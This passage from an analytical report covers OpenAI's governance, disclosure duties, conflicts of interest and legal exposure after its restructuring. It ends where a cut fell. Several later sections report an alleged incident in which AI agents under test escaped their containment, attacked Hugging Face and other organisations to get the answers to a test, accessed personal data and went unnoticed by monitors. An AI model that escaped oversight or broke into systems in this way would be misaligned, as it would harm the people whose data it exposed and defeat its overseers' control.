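| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the states; training for directors |
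| Partly compliant or uncertain | 2 | Protecting teenagers; committees of independent directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; resources for the Foundation; independence of OpenAI Group's board |
| Too early to tell | 2 | The second independent Foundation director; the public report |

The largest group is "presumed compliant." In most of these cases, the campaigners saw no sign of a breach but had no way to check. Bonta and Jennings may know much more, since their offices are supposed to meet OpenAI's executives every quarter.

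OpenAI promised to publish a public report "at least annually", but it had not published one by early September 2026, and it is unclear whether it has done so since. The agreement gives no date for the first report, though the promise suggests it was due by late October 2026, a year after the recapitalization. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the committee had delayed models, what staff the committee had, and whether the Foundation's powers would survive a stock market listing. Without such answers, the public could learn very little from the report even if it met the formal requirement.

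On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee, to its board but not to the company's. California's wording refers to a "current" director, which could mean that someone already on both boards had to leave the company's. Delaware requires only that two Foundation directors not sit on the company's board, and even OpenAI's critics accept that Christiano's appointment met that requirement.

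He has the expertise that Not For Private Gain asked for a year earlier. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. If a decision needs six votes, Christiano and Kolter would have to persuade four of those nine to vote against a company they also help run. Two other directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, serve on both boards, and each runs a business that is a significant OpenAI customer.

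The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published for the first anniversary, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent." It probably comes from Eyes on OpenAI, the coalition that Orson Aguilar leads, because it refers to a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its publishers' own work, and the coalition wrote to him with very similar complaints. The criticism of the overlapping boards is fair. The complaint about the timing of Christiano's appointment is weaker, because OpenAI made the appointment about six weeks before the deadline. The report card also suggests that the appointment was a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. That may be true, but Christiano would still have the same vote as any other director.

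The card was harsher on safety, accusing OpenAI of removing safety from its mission and of dismantling safety teams since then. The first charge concerns the language OpenAI uses to describe its mission, whereas the agreement protects the legal purpose in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain reported no known change to the mission since the restructuring. The second charge is partly misdated, because OpenAI closed two of the four teams on the card's list, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, well before it signed anything with California.

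The best evidence in OpenAI's favor is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had held up others, and that nobody had pushed back. An ordinary company might also delay a product for safety reasons, but no charity's committee could insist that it do so.

Kolter left out important details in his testimony, including which models were involved and how long the delays lasted. The committee already had these powers before the recapitalization, so some of the delays may have happened under the old structure. Still, his sworn testimony makes it hard to argue that the committee simply approves whatever the company wants.

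It is less clear that the committee can find problems for itself. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that they have any staff of their own. Until Christiano arrived, everyone on the committee except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Paragraph 13 entitles the Foundation to free help from OpenAI Group, including access to its employees, research and models, and lets the Foundation's board decide how much is reasonable if the two disagree. The Foundation could therefore ask for far more support than it seems to have. By September it had hired staff to make grants but had no chief executive.

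When Musk's lawyers asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, about safety staff at the nonprofit, he testified that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization." His answer leaves out the Foundation's job of checking the company's work, which the attorneys general had spent a year trying to protect. He was answering a question about research, though, and it makes sense for the company to employ the researchers.

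Not For Private Gain says the Hugging Face incident may show that OpenAI broke its promise to consider only the mission on safety. The incident suggests that something went wrong with OpenAI's safeguards, but it doesn't show that directors put profit first, or even that the decisions reached them. Staff can make a serious mistake without anyone thinking about shareholders. To prove a breach of paragraph 8, a state would need to know what the directors were told and why they decided as they did.

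OpenAI said that the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation of the incident. In August 2026 it also promised new safeguards and an update to its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The agreement recognized the committee's power to block a release even when the framework's thresholds would allow it, but the existing version of the framework, from April 2025, did not yet mention that power.

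Paragraph 15 requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. If independence only means not working for the company, every director except Altman qualifies. Critics also consider the directors' other interests. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the California agreement, while Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras.

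Eyes on OpenAI called these holdings "evidence of self-dealing" in a letter to Bonta, ArcaMax reported, and argued that OpenAI should have followed the California procedure for approving such transactions. That procedure is for charities, and it's less clear that it applies to a contract made by a company that a charity controls. The shareholdings give a reason to doubt whether the board should be the only judge of its members' independence, though they don't prove that OpenAI paid too much or that D'Angelo took part in the decision.

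The coalition has asked Bonta to revisit the agreement. In an announcement from the Economic Security Project, it called for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI goes public, and for a review of whether the Foundation's governance protects it from conflicts of interest. Bonta does not have to do either. To reopen the deal itself, he would probably need to show that OpenAI had given him false or incomplete information, or had broken one of its commitments. Evidence that the terms were too weak would not be enough.

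### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

Both states took legal steps against OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, but neither appears to have invoked its 2025 agreement.

Delaware's Department of Justice served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena after the Hugging Face incident (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). The subpoena's legal basis is uncertain. Attorney General Jennings might have relied on her power to supervise charities, on consumer law, or on the commitments OpenAI made to her. If she used her power over charities, she could ask whether the Foundation's directors had done their duty to humanity. Under consumer law, she would be asking for the kind of explanation she could demand from an ordinary company such as Google.

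California Attorney General Bonta served his own subpoena as part of an investigation into cybersecurity risks, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. In November 2026 he sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to ordinary companies too. Bonta writes that AI companies have to act safely and lawfully "like any business." He could have brought these claims even if OpenAI had no charity.

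He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI has not yet had a chance to answer this accusation in court. Paragraph 18 was supposed to give his office timely information about OpenAI's operations, and by then there should have been about four quarterly meetings with executives. Few companies owe an attorney general anything similar, but if Bonta is right, those meetings did not get him the information he needed.

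Bonta could have argued that withholding the information also broke the agreement, and he still could, in the same San Francisco court. He probably had practical reasons to start with the unfair competition law. It allows civil penalties, while the agreement sets none. It also doesn't require him to prove what OpenAI's directors were thinking, or to persuade a judge to interpret a promise that no court has examined.

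## What OpenAI must disclose and to whom

Bonta can subpoena OpenAI's records, but reporters, customers and researchers mostly have to rely on what the law makes OpenAI publish. OpenAI Group is a private company and can keep most information private, while the Foundation is a charity and has to show its tax returns to anyone who asks. If OpenAI Group lists its shares on a stock exchange, it will have to publish far more than it or the Foundation does now.

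| Kind of organisation | What it must make public | What outsiders learn about OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Private company | Its charter, and little else | The company's official purpose and the Foundation's special shares, but no accounts |
| Charity | Yearly tax returns and its application for tax exemption | The Foundation's assets, grants and top salaries, but very little about the business |
| Listed company | A prospectus, then yearly and quarterly reports | After a listing: audited profits and losses, large shareholders, executives' pay and some of their conflicts of interest |

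Private companies don't have to publish their accounts, so some of the best evidence about OpenAI's finances has come from Microsoft, which must publish its own. In October 2025 Microsoft told its shareholders that OpenAI's losses had cut its quarterly profit by $3.1 billion. Reporters used that figure and Microsoft's stake of about 27 percent to estimate that OpenAI had lost more than $11 billion in that quarter. The estimate is rough because the two companies' accounts may treat some costs differently. A large listed shareholder might reveal any private company's losses in the same way.

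### What a charity's tax return leaves out

An ordinary company's tax return is confidential, but OpenAI's charity, like other American charities, must let anyone inspect its last three yearly returns, which cover its directors, best-paid staff, assets and grants. It must also make public its application for tax exemption, which had to describe its planned activities. A charity of this kind can remove donors' names from the public copy of its returns, so nobody could use the returns to check how much Musk had given.

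OpenAI does nearly all its work in companies that the charity controls, and the charity's tax return includes little about them. A charity reports basic facts about a separate subsidiary, such as the subsidiary's name, its line of business and the charity's share of its income and assets. The charity doesn't have to attach the subsidiary's accounts or disclose its customers, contracts or spending on safety.

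For the end of 2024, for example, the nonprofit reported only its own net assets of $14 million, although investors had valued the business at $157 billion three months earlier. For the end of 2025, after the recapitalization, it reported $167 billion. These returns show that the charity became much richer, but not whether the business was making money.

The returns also give an incomplete picture of insiders' interests. The nonprofit reported that Altman was paid about $76,000 in 2023, including his pay from the business. But charities mainly report their own transactions with insiders, and OpenAI made its deals with companies in which Altman had invested through the business.

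The information also arrives late. The New York Times reported on the Foundation's 2025 return on 1 December 2026, eleven months after the year ended. A large listed company must normally publish its annual report within 60 days of the end of its financial year, and each quarterly report within 40 days of the end of the quarter.

### The promise to show documents to anyone

OpenAI once offered to disclose more than the law required. From its founding, it said in its tax filings that any member of the public could review its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules. When Wired asked for them in December 2023, soon after Altman's dismissal and return, OpenAI said its policy had changed and provided only a financial statement that left out most of its operations, according to RightsTech's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public*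 (2024).

Contxto's *OpenAI Reverses Transparency Pledge, Denies Access to Key Documents* (2024) reported that a spokesperson, Niko Felix, told Wired that OpenAI had changed the policy in 2022 to match industry standards, under which companies don't hand out internal documents. That reasonably describes how technology companies behave, but OpenAI had made the promise as a charity and was now defending its withdrawal by comparing itself to ordinary companies.

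The promise was probably not binding. Every charity must state truthfully on its tax form whether and how it made these documents available during the year, but it may answer that it didn't. OpenAI could therefore change its practice as long as it changed its answer too. If it had repeated the old answer after 2022, it would have given the tax agency false information, but Wired still would have had no right to the documents. A donor who could prove that they donated because of the promise might have a better argument. By contrast, California can go to court over the yearly public report that OpenAI promised in the 2025 agreement.

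The public could still get some governing documents elsewhere, since the charity's certificate of incorporation is a public record. Losing access to the conflict-of-interest policy mattered more, because it might have shown what power the new board had over Altman's outside investments while people were asking why the old board had dismissed him.

### What came out in court

The public learned much more about those investments from Musk's lawsuit. On 12 May 2026 his lawyer showed the court a list of Altman's stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The stakes were worth more than $2 billion in total at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest, worth $1.7 billion, was in Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant and has no revenue. Altman also held $633 million in the payments company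 Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on drugs against ageing.

The trial also revealed what insiders owned in OpenAI itself. Brockman testified that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *OpenAI president discloses his $30b stake in the company* (2026). Altman has often said he has no direct stake, but he confirmed in court that he has an indirect one through the start-up investor Y Combinator, Bloomberg Government reported.

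Someone who owns part of a supplier has a conflict of interest if they also help decide whether OpenAI should buy from it, because a deal that is bad for OpenAI could still make them richer. Owning the stake isn't misconduct in itself. Altman first invested in Helion in 2015, years before OpenAI needed much electricity.

Altman defended himself by saying that he had stayed out of the decisions. He testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" when Helion agreed in 2024 to supply OpenAI with energy in future. He said that other people had been in the room for OpenAI's deal with Reddit the same year, and that the board had to approve the final terms. TokenFeed reported that Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, described Altman in court as transparent and said Altman had recused himself from the Helion discussions. Taylor may also have a conflict, because he runs the software company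 Sierra, and critics point out in the *OpenAI Report Card* that Sierra is an OpenAI "Frontier Partner".

Recusal is a normal safeguard, but it doesn't fully resolve Altman's conflict of interest over Helion. He also testified that in late 2022 he had asked the board to explore working with the company and had vouched for the deal. The directors were therefore considering an idea from a chief executive who stood to gain from it. They might still have judged it fairly if they knew the size of his stake and could get independent advice.

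The conflicts also differ in size. Altman's stake in the chip maker Cerebras was worth $3.2 million, and his Helion stake was worth more than 500 times as much. The Cerebras stake was a tiny part of a fortune that Forbes put at $4 billion, so it seems unlikely that he would risk a badly chosen multibillion-dollar computing contract for it.

One conflict was already public. Altman's stake in Reddit, worth over $600 million on the day Reddit went public in 2024, appeared in Reddit's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates stock markets. That disclosure came from Reddit's duties as a listed company, not from OpenAI's charity or mission.

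### Questions from Congress and the states

The House Oversight Committee began asking about the conflicts four days before the list appeared in court. Its chairman, James Comer, wrote to Altman that the committee wanted to ensure that executives did not use charitable funds to inflate the value of companies they had invested in (House Oversight Committee, 2026). He cited a Wall Street Journal report that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a $35 billion valuation.

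Helion's previous valuation was $5.4 billion. If OpenAI had paid the proposed price, Altman's $1.7 billion stake would have been worth about $11 billion on paper. According to the same report, some employees avoided an internal chat channel about the idea because they worried their messages might end up in court.

Comer asked for a briefing and for all of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, along with documents about the audit committee that reviews conflicts involving directors and officers. He wanted them by 22 May. The request included the rules that OpenAI had refused to give Wired. OpenAI's charitable origin gave him a reason to ask, but he didn't need it, because House rules let his committee investigate any matter at any time.

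Ten Republican attorneys general wrote to the SEC on 12 May, asking it to make sure OpenAI disclosed executives' conflicts of interest and transactions before selling shares to the public. They were worried about state pension funds, many of which own funds that track the whole stock market and so would become "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). The same argument would apply to any company large enough to be in those funds.

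In June another group of attorneys general asked OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was cooperating.

OpenAI discloses less to people who have no legal power to compel it. After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked OpenAI to release logs of what its models had done. OpenAI referred him to a conference presentation, a blog post and outside researchers' assessments. In his reply, Casar (2026) called that response "insufficient" and complained that the logs were still missing. A single member of Congress can't issue a subpoena, and Fortune (2026) reported that no US law then required OpenAI to disclose such incidents.

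### The planned share sale

A stock market listing would force OpenAI to publish much more. On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* that it had sent the agency a draft of its S-1, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. It added, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it."

The SEC lets companies submit draft registration statements confidentially so that its staff can ask for corrections before investors see them. A company must normally publish the statement at least 15 days before it starts promoting the shares to investors. Until then, OpenAI can revise or drop its plans without publishing its accounts.

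OpenAI is in no hurry to go public. In September, Altman said a public share sale in 2026 would come at an "ill-advised moment" because of the work needed on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). In November, Brockman said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). EconoTimes reported that by 1 December OpenAI was aiming for the first half of 2027 and had lowered its targets for a private fundraising round after investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

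OpenAI said in its June announcement that some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company", but did not name them. Altman gave a fuller reason in September, telling Fortune that OpenAI had put up with its "incredibly complicated structure" so that it could make decisions that were not obviously good for shareholders. He may be right that investors who watch the share price every day would make such decisions harder. But waiting to go public also postpones the audited accounts that would help outsiders see whether OpenAI is making those decisions.

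In April, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", for instance in how it measures revenue (Fortune, 2026). That should make the figures it eventually publishes more reliable, though it doesn't let outsiders see them any sooner.

A prospectus would not reveal everything that came out at the trial. Under the SEC's long-standing rules, a company must describe transactions worth more than $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest. But owning less than 10 percent of the other company usually doesn't count as a material interest. Altman's $1.7 billion stake is about 31 percent of Helion at its $5.4 billion valuation, so OpenAI would have to describe its dealings with Helion. His stakes in Stripe and Cerebras are far below 10 percent, so OpenAI could probably leave out its dealings with them.

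Prospectuses can also have gaps. SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds, complained that SpaceX's S-1 did not mention that most of the founders of its AI business, xAI, had left. SOC owned no SpaceX shares, but it could compare the S-1 with what it knew and write to the SEC about the omission, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's draft this way because it is confidential.

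### Warning investors about the charity

The coalition Eyes on OpenAI has asked the SEC to pause the share sale, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI fully discloses what the Foundation's control could mean for investors. Two of its members explained the request in Fortune, noting that OpenAI Group's charter doesn't define the "safety and security decisions" over which the Foundation has authority (Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). They also point out that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board, which would let it control the company without losing money if the share price fell.

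Investors should know both of these things. Some of the coalition's other points are weaker, such as Aguilar and Bracy's claim that the structure is unprecedented because no American charity of OpenAI's type has taken a company it controls public. Investors already buy shares in listed companies that charities control, including Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey. The rule that OpenAI Group's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety questions is more unusual than control by a charity.

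They also warn that a court or regulator could order the company to give the Foundation more shares, because no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation had received a fair price. Delaware's attorney general did hire an outside financial adviser to help review the deal. But investors, who would want to know how likely such an order is, have no independent appraisal to read.

The coalition's main concern is the public, but it has to base its argument on investors' interests because protecting investors is the SEC's job. The Foundation's power to stop a model might protect the public, but OpenAI would have to explain that power in its prospectus because it might cost investors money.

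### What investors can learn and what the public can learn

Investors in a private company can get information in two ways that the public can't. They can negotiate for it before they invest, and under Delaware law, shareholders can ask to inspect some company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing.

Going public would reduce this difference, because anyone can read a listed company's reports. But OpenAI would still decide what to report mainly by whether a reasonable investor would consider it important. If a feature made some users lonelier but also made them use ChatGPT more, and OpenAI expected no lawsuits or lost sales, it might not have to report the loneliness, although a charity meant to benefit humanity ought to care about it.

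Investors who lost money on shares because of a false prospectus could also sue, which people who never bought shares usually can't do. But OpenAI's shareholders would have less power than usual to act on what they read, because the Foundation chooses the directors. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen warned in 2025 that the plan to keep the nonprofit in control would protect the company from "basic shareholder accountability".

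Outsiders can sometimes learn about OpenAI by requesting public records from the government. Aguilar and Bracy say that California's attorney general confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI in response to their request. Public records laws cover the attorney general's office but not OpenAI or its Foundation, and these laws usually let officials withhold the contents of an investigation.

### Former employees and the exit agreements

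When a company discloses little, the public depends more on employees who are willing to talk. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which was often worth a great deal.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused. He expected this to cost him equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

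Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take the equity back. He may have signed them without reading them closely. But departing employees could not have known that OpenAI would never use the power, so the threat could still keep them quiet.

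OpenAI dropped the provision within days. It also released former employees from their promise not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise to them. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had discouraged staff from reporting problems to regulators. OpenAI answered that its policies protected employees' right to make such reports. The SEC's rule against obstructing whistleblowers covers private companies too, so the complaint didn't depend on OpenAI's charitable structure.

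Many ordinary companies pay departing staff to promise not to criticise them. Threatening to take away pay that staff have already earned is much harsher, and it was especially damaging at OpenAI because the nonprofit's board relied partly on employees to learn what was happening in the business.

### Subpoenas to critics

In August 2025 more than 100 AI experts, former OpenAI staff and others signed an open letter calling for more transparency about the restructuring. OpenAI did not have to answer it. The organisers included The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, and Not For Private Gain's lead authors, according to Encode (2025), an AI policy group.

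OpenAI could demand information from its critics, however, because Musk's lawsuit allowed it to subpoena people outside the case. It subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and The Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his door at dinner time with a subpoena, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about a California AI safety bill. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, said that OpenAI had asked for the group's communications with journalists, congressional offices and former employees about the restructuring.

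Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk in court and had not fully disclosed its funding, and that this raised legitimate questions about who was behind it. Calvin and Johnston said Musk did not fund their groups. OpenAI had a fair reason to ask, since a competitor was suing it. But it didn't need every message a group had sent to a reporter to find out who funded the group, and the safety bill had little to do with whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust.

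An ordinary company in the same lawsuit could have sent the same subpoenas, and a group with only a few employees would have found them just as expensive to answer. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, made one of the sharpest objections. He wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that OpenAI's duty to all of humanity set a very high bar for its behavior. He said he might be risking his career by writing it.

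## When public statements about mission and safety carry legal liability

Achiam judged OpenAI by its duty to all of humanity, but no court would penalise a company for falling short of a phrase that broad. Laws against deceiving the public apply to statements that can turn out to be false, and OpenAI makes many of these, such as its claims about how it tests and monitors its models. Since June 2026, at least ten states have sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading people about safety. These cases could cost OpenAI a great deal, but they rely on laws that apply to any company.

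### Boasts and factual claims

Lawyers call vague self-praise "puffery". A restaurant can say it serves the best soup in the world, because no reasonable customer takes that as fact and nobody could prove it wrong. But customers may rely on a claim that the soup contains no nuts, and a laboratory can check it.

In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), a dispute between sellers of grass seed, a federal appeals court treated the slogan "Less is More" as puffery. It did not treat "50% Less Mowing" as puffery, because that claim could be measured.

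A company's promise can be deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, but breaking the promise later does not by itself make it false. A true statement can also mislead by leaving something out, as when a home seller mentions two leaks but not twenty others.

### The laws that bind every company

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Violating almost any other law makes a practice unlawful. Courts disagree about how to define an unfair practice, but they often weigh its harm against the company's reasons for it. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone lost money.

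A company can also be sued over what it says about its own ethics. In the 1990s Nike publicly defended the treatment of workers in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued because he thought some of Nike's statements were false. Nike argued that the US constitution protected its statements as part of a public debate.

In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court ruled 4–3 that the state's consumer laws could apply to Nike's public statements, because the company was making factual claims about its own business to potential customers. The court did not decide whether the claims were false, and Nike settled the next year. OpenAI could raise Nike's free-speech defence for its research posts on safety, but it would have to explain how those posts differ from Nike's statements.

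Kasky did not claim any loss of his own. Since voters tightened the law in 2004, a private person can sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice. A ChatGPT subscriber who paid because of a false safety claim might have a case, but has no right to enforce OpenAI's mission.

California regularly uses this law against ordinary companies. In 2025, for example, its Attorney General sued Sling TV, a television streaming service (*Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, 2025).

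The federal ban on deceptive practices is similar. It covers statements and omissions that are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce the ban, but others can ask it to act. *In re OpenAI* (2024), filed by the privacy group EPIC, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and obtain an injunction.

Federal law may be harder to enforce against a charity than against a company. The FTC has authority over corporations that do business for their own profit or their members' profit, which excludes most genuine charities. That authority plainly covers OpenAI Group, but the Foundation could argue that it does not cover the Foundation itself.

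### Which of OpenAI's statements a court could test

| What OpenAI tells the public | What a court could check | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Its mission is that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | Almost nothing | A goal too broad to be false |
| It is "not a normal company" | Whether a charity controls it, which is true | Puffery |
| Its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (Charter) | Whom the directors legally serve | Mostly an aspiration |
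| It will stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI (Charter) | Whether OpenAI ever meant this | A promise, deceptive only if insincere |
| It monitors its models and tests them in secure environments | Records of the tests, alerts and staffing | A factual claim |

OpenAI could pursue its mission badly for years without making the mission statement false. The phrase "not a normal company" is almost as hard to prove false, because it could mean so many things. But if OpenAI told customers that an independent charity approved every model before release, someone could check that claim.

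The Charter's promise to stop competing is more specific, but still hard to enforce under consumer law. If a careful rival came close to building AGI and OpenAI kept racing against it, OpenAI would look hypocritical. But a state would have to show that OpenAI did not intend to keep the promise when it made it, or kept advertising it after deciding to ignore it. The state would also have to explain why the promise mattered to people choosing a chatbot.

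OpenAI's claims about testing are the most likely to create liability, though their exact wording matters. Whether monitoring is "robust" is partly a matter of opinion, but if OpenAI claims that it monitors its experiments constantly, a court can determine whether any person or system was doing so.

The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their safety statements vague, because prosecutors can compare a detailed policy with a company's conduct but can do little with a general claim to care about safety. California has limited this problem for the largest AI developers with SB 53, a 2025 law that requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it, whatever their corporate structure.

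### The word "safely"

In February 2026 Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, pointed out that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax return. In its return for 2023, the nonprofit described its aim as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." In its return for 2024, it said its mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity."

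OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax return is less significant than it sounds, though it looks bad for a company that was restructuring to attract investors. OpenAI had already described its mission without that word in its 2018 Charter, which goes on to say that OpenAI will try to build safe AGI. The nonprofit adopted similar wording as its legal purpose in 2020. The change made the tax return match those documents and did not release the Foundation from any duty.

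The change probably makes little difference to liability for deception either. A company doesn't deceive anyone by promising less from now on, and it remains liable for false claims it made earlier. Few people are likely to have chosen ChatGPT because of one word in a tax filing. OpenAI also removed the phrase about financial return. That arguably made the filing more accurate, because the phrase had become hard to defend as a description of a business with investors to repay.

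### California's suit over the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a research environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents appeared to be trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and that they accessed five customer datasets but did not affect its other customer-facing models or applications.

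OpenAI did not learn of its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face until days later, when Hugging Face told it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that OpenAI has since warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. According to California, some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

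In August a group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the incident and asked it to stop the tests that had led to the breach until it could show it could run them safely, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco, making two claims.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, alleging that it misled customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped. One of those policies, the Preparedness Framework, called for continuous monitoring that OpenAI did not have in place, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging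 its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

OpenAI can reply that an attack does not prove its statements false. A bank that truthfully advertises its guards can still be robbed. Bonta will need to show that the monitoring was much weaker than OpenAI described, not just that it failed once. The delay in noticing the attack helps him, because a company that watches its experiments constantly should not have to learn of an attack from the victim. Earlier escapes would help him even more if OpenAI knew about them and kept giving the same assurances.

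A public nuisance, such as smoke drifting over a town, unreasonably interferes with a right shared by a whole community or a large number of people. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is a nuisance because it endangers anyone who relies on computers connected to the internet. This claim could succeed even if every statement OpenAI made about safety were true.

California courts have applied nuisance law to companies that knowingly promoted a dangerous product. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld much of a judgment against three companies for promoting lead paint for use inside homes. That paint was already on the walls of many houses, but most of the harm Bonta fears has not happened yet, and OpenAI can point to safeguards it has added since July. A judge might still think that dozens of escapes make another one likely enough to require a court order.

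### Eighty incidents or 27

OpenAI acknowledged to Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to allegations that Xinhua reported. If both figures are right, OpenAI had disclosed at most a third of the incidents to the public.

Whether this was deceptive depends on how OpenAI presented the 27 incidents. If it implied that the list was complete, people would have thought the problem was much smaller than it was. The gap would be easier to defend if OpenAI presented them as examples, or as the incidents it had finished investigating. The two counts may also define loss of control differently. The term could cover both an agent that briefly reaches a forbidden website and one that attacks another company, though few people would consider these equally serious.

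Even if the explanation is innocent, the public was poorly informed. Bonta could get the larger number because he has the power to investigate, and the public learned it because he sued.

### What OpenAI could have to pay or change

Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends mostly on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company valued at hundreds of billions of dollars. If a million Californians saw a misleading statement and the court counted one violation per person, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

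Courts have some freedom in how they count violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh. The trial judge had counted individual marketing communications as violations, which can produce a large total. California Attorney General Rob Bonta would first need to show how many of OpenAI's statements were deceptive and how many people in California they reached.

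He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and return money it obtained improperly. This might recover less than expected, because the profit from an experiment on unreleased models is hard to estimate.

A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than any money OpenAI had to pay. A judge might require stronger isolation of the models during tests, or outside monitoring, and punish OpenAI for disobeying. An order would let California enforce specific safeguards itself instead of relying on the Foundation's committee, though judges may hesitate to design experiments for an AI laboratory.

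### A suit against a charity that does not rely on charity law

California Attorney General Bonta sued the Foundation as well as OpenAI Group, but he does not appear to be using his powers over charities or relying on the Foundation's charitable purpose or the 2025 agreement. The complaint's caption cites no charity law, and in the introduction he calls OpenAI "a leading artificial intelligence business" and bases his case on its testing and its public assurances.

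If he finds evidence that the Foundation's directors neglected their duties, he could still use the structure indirectly, because a breach of charity law can also count as an unlawful business practice.

The complaint's opening groups the two defendants together as "OpenAI", but a court would have to assess their liability separately. A parent organisation is not normally liable for everything its subsidiary does. California would have to show that the Foundation took part in the misconduct, made misleading statements itself, or was so entangled with the company that the court should ignore the legal separation.

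The Foundation's obvious defence is that OpenAI Group runs the experiments. But the Foundation can require safeguards and shares directors with the company, and both facts could become evidence against it, depending on what its directors knew. Delaware's separate subpoena might also produce such evidence.

### OpenAI's reply

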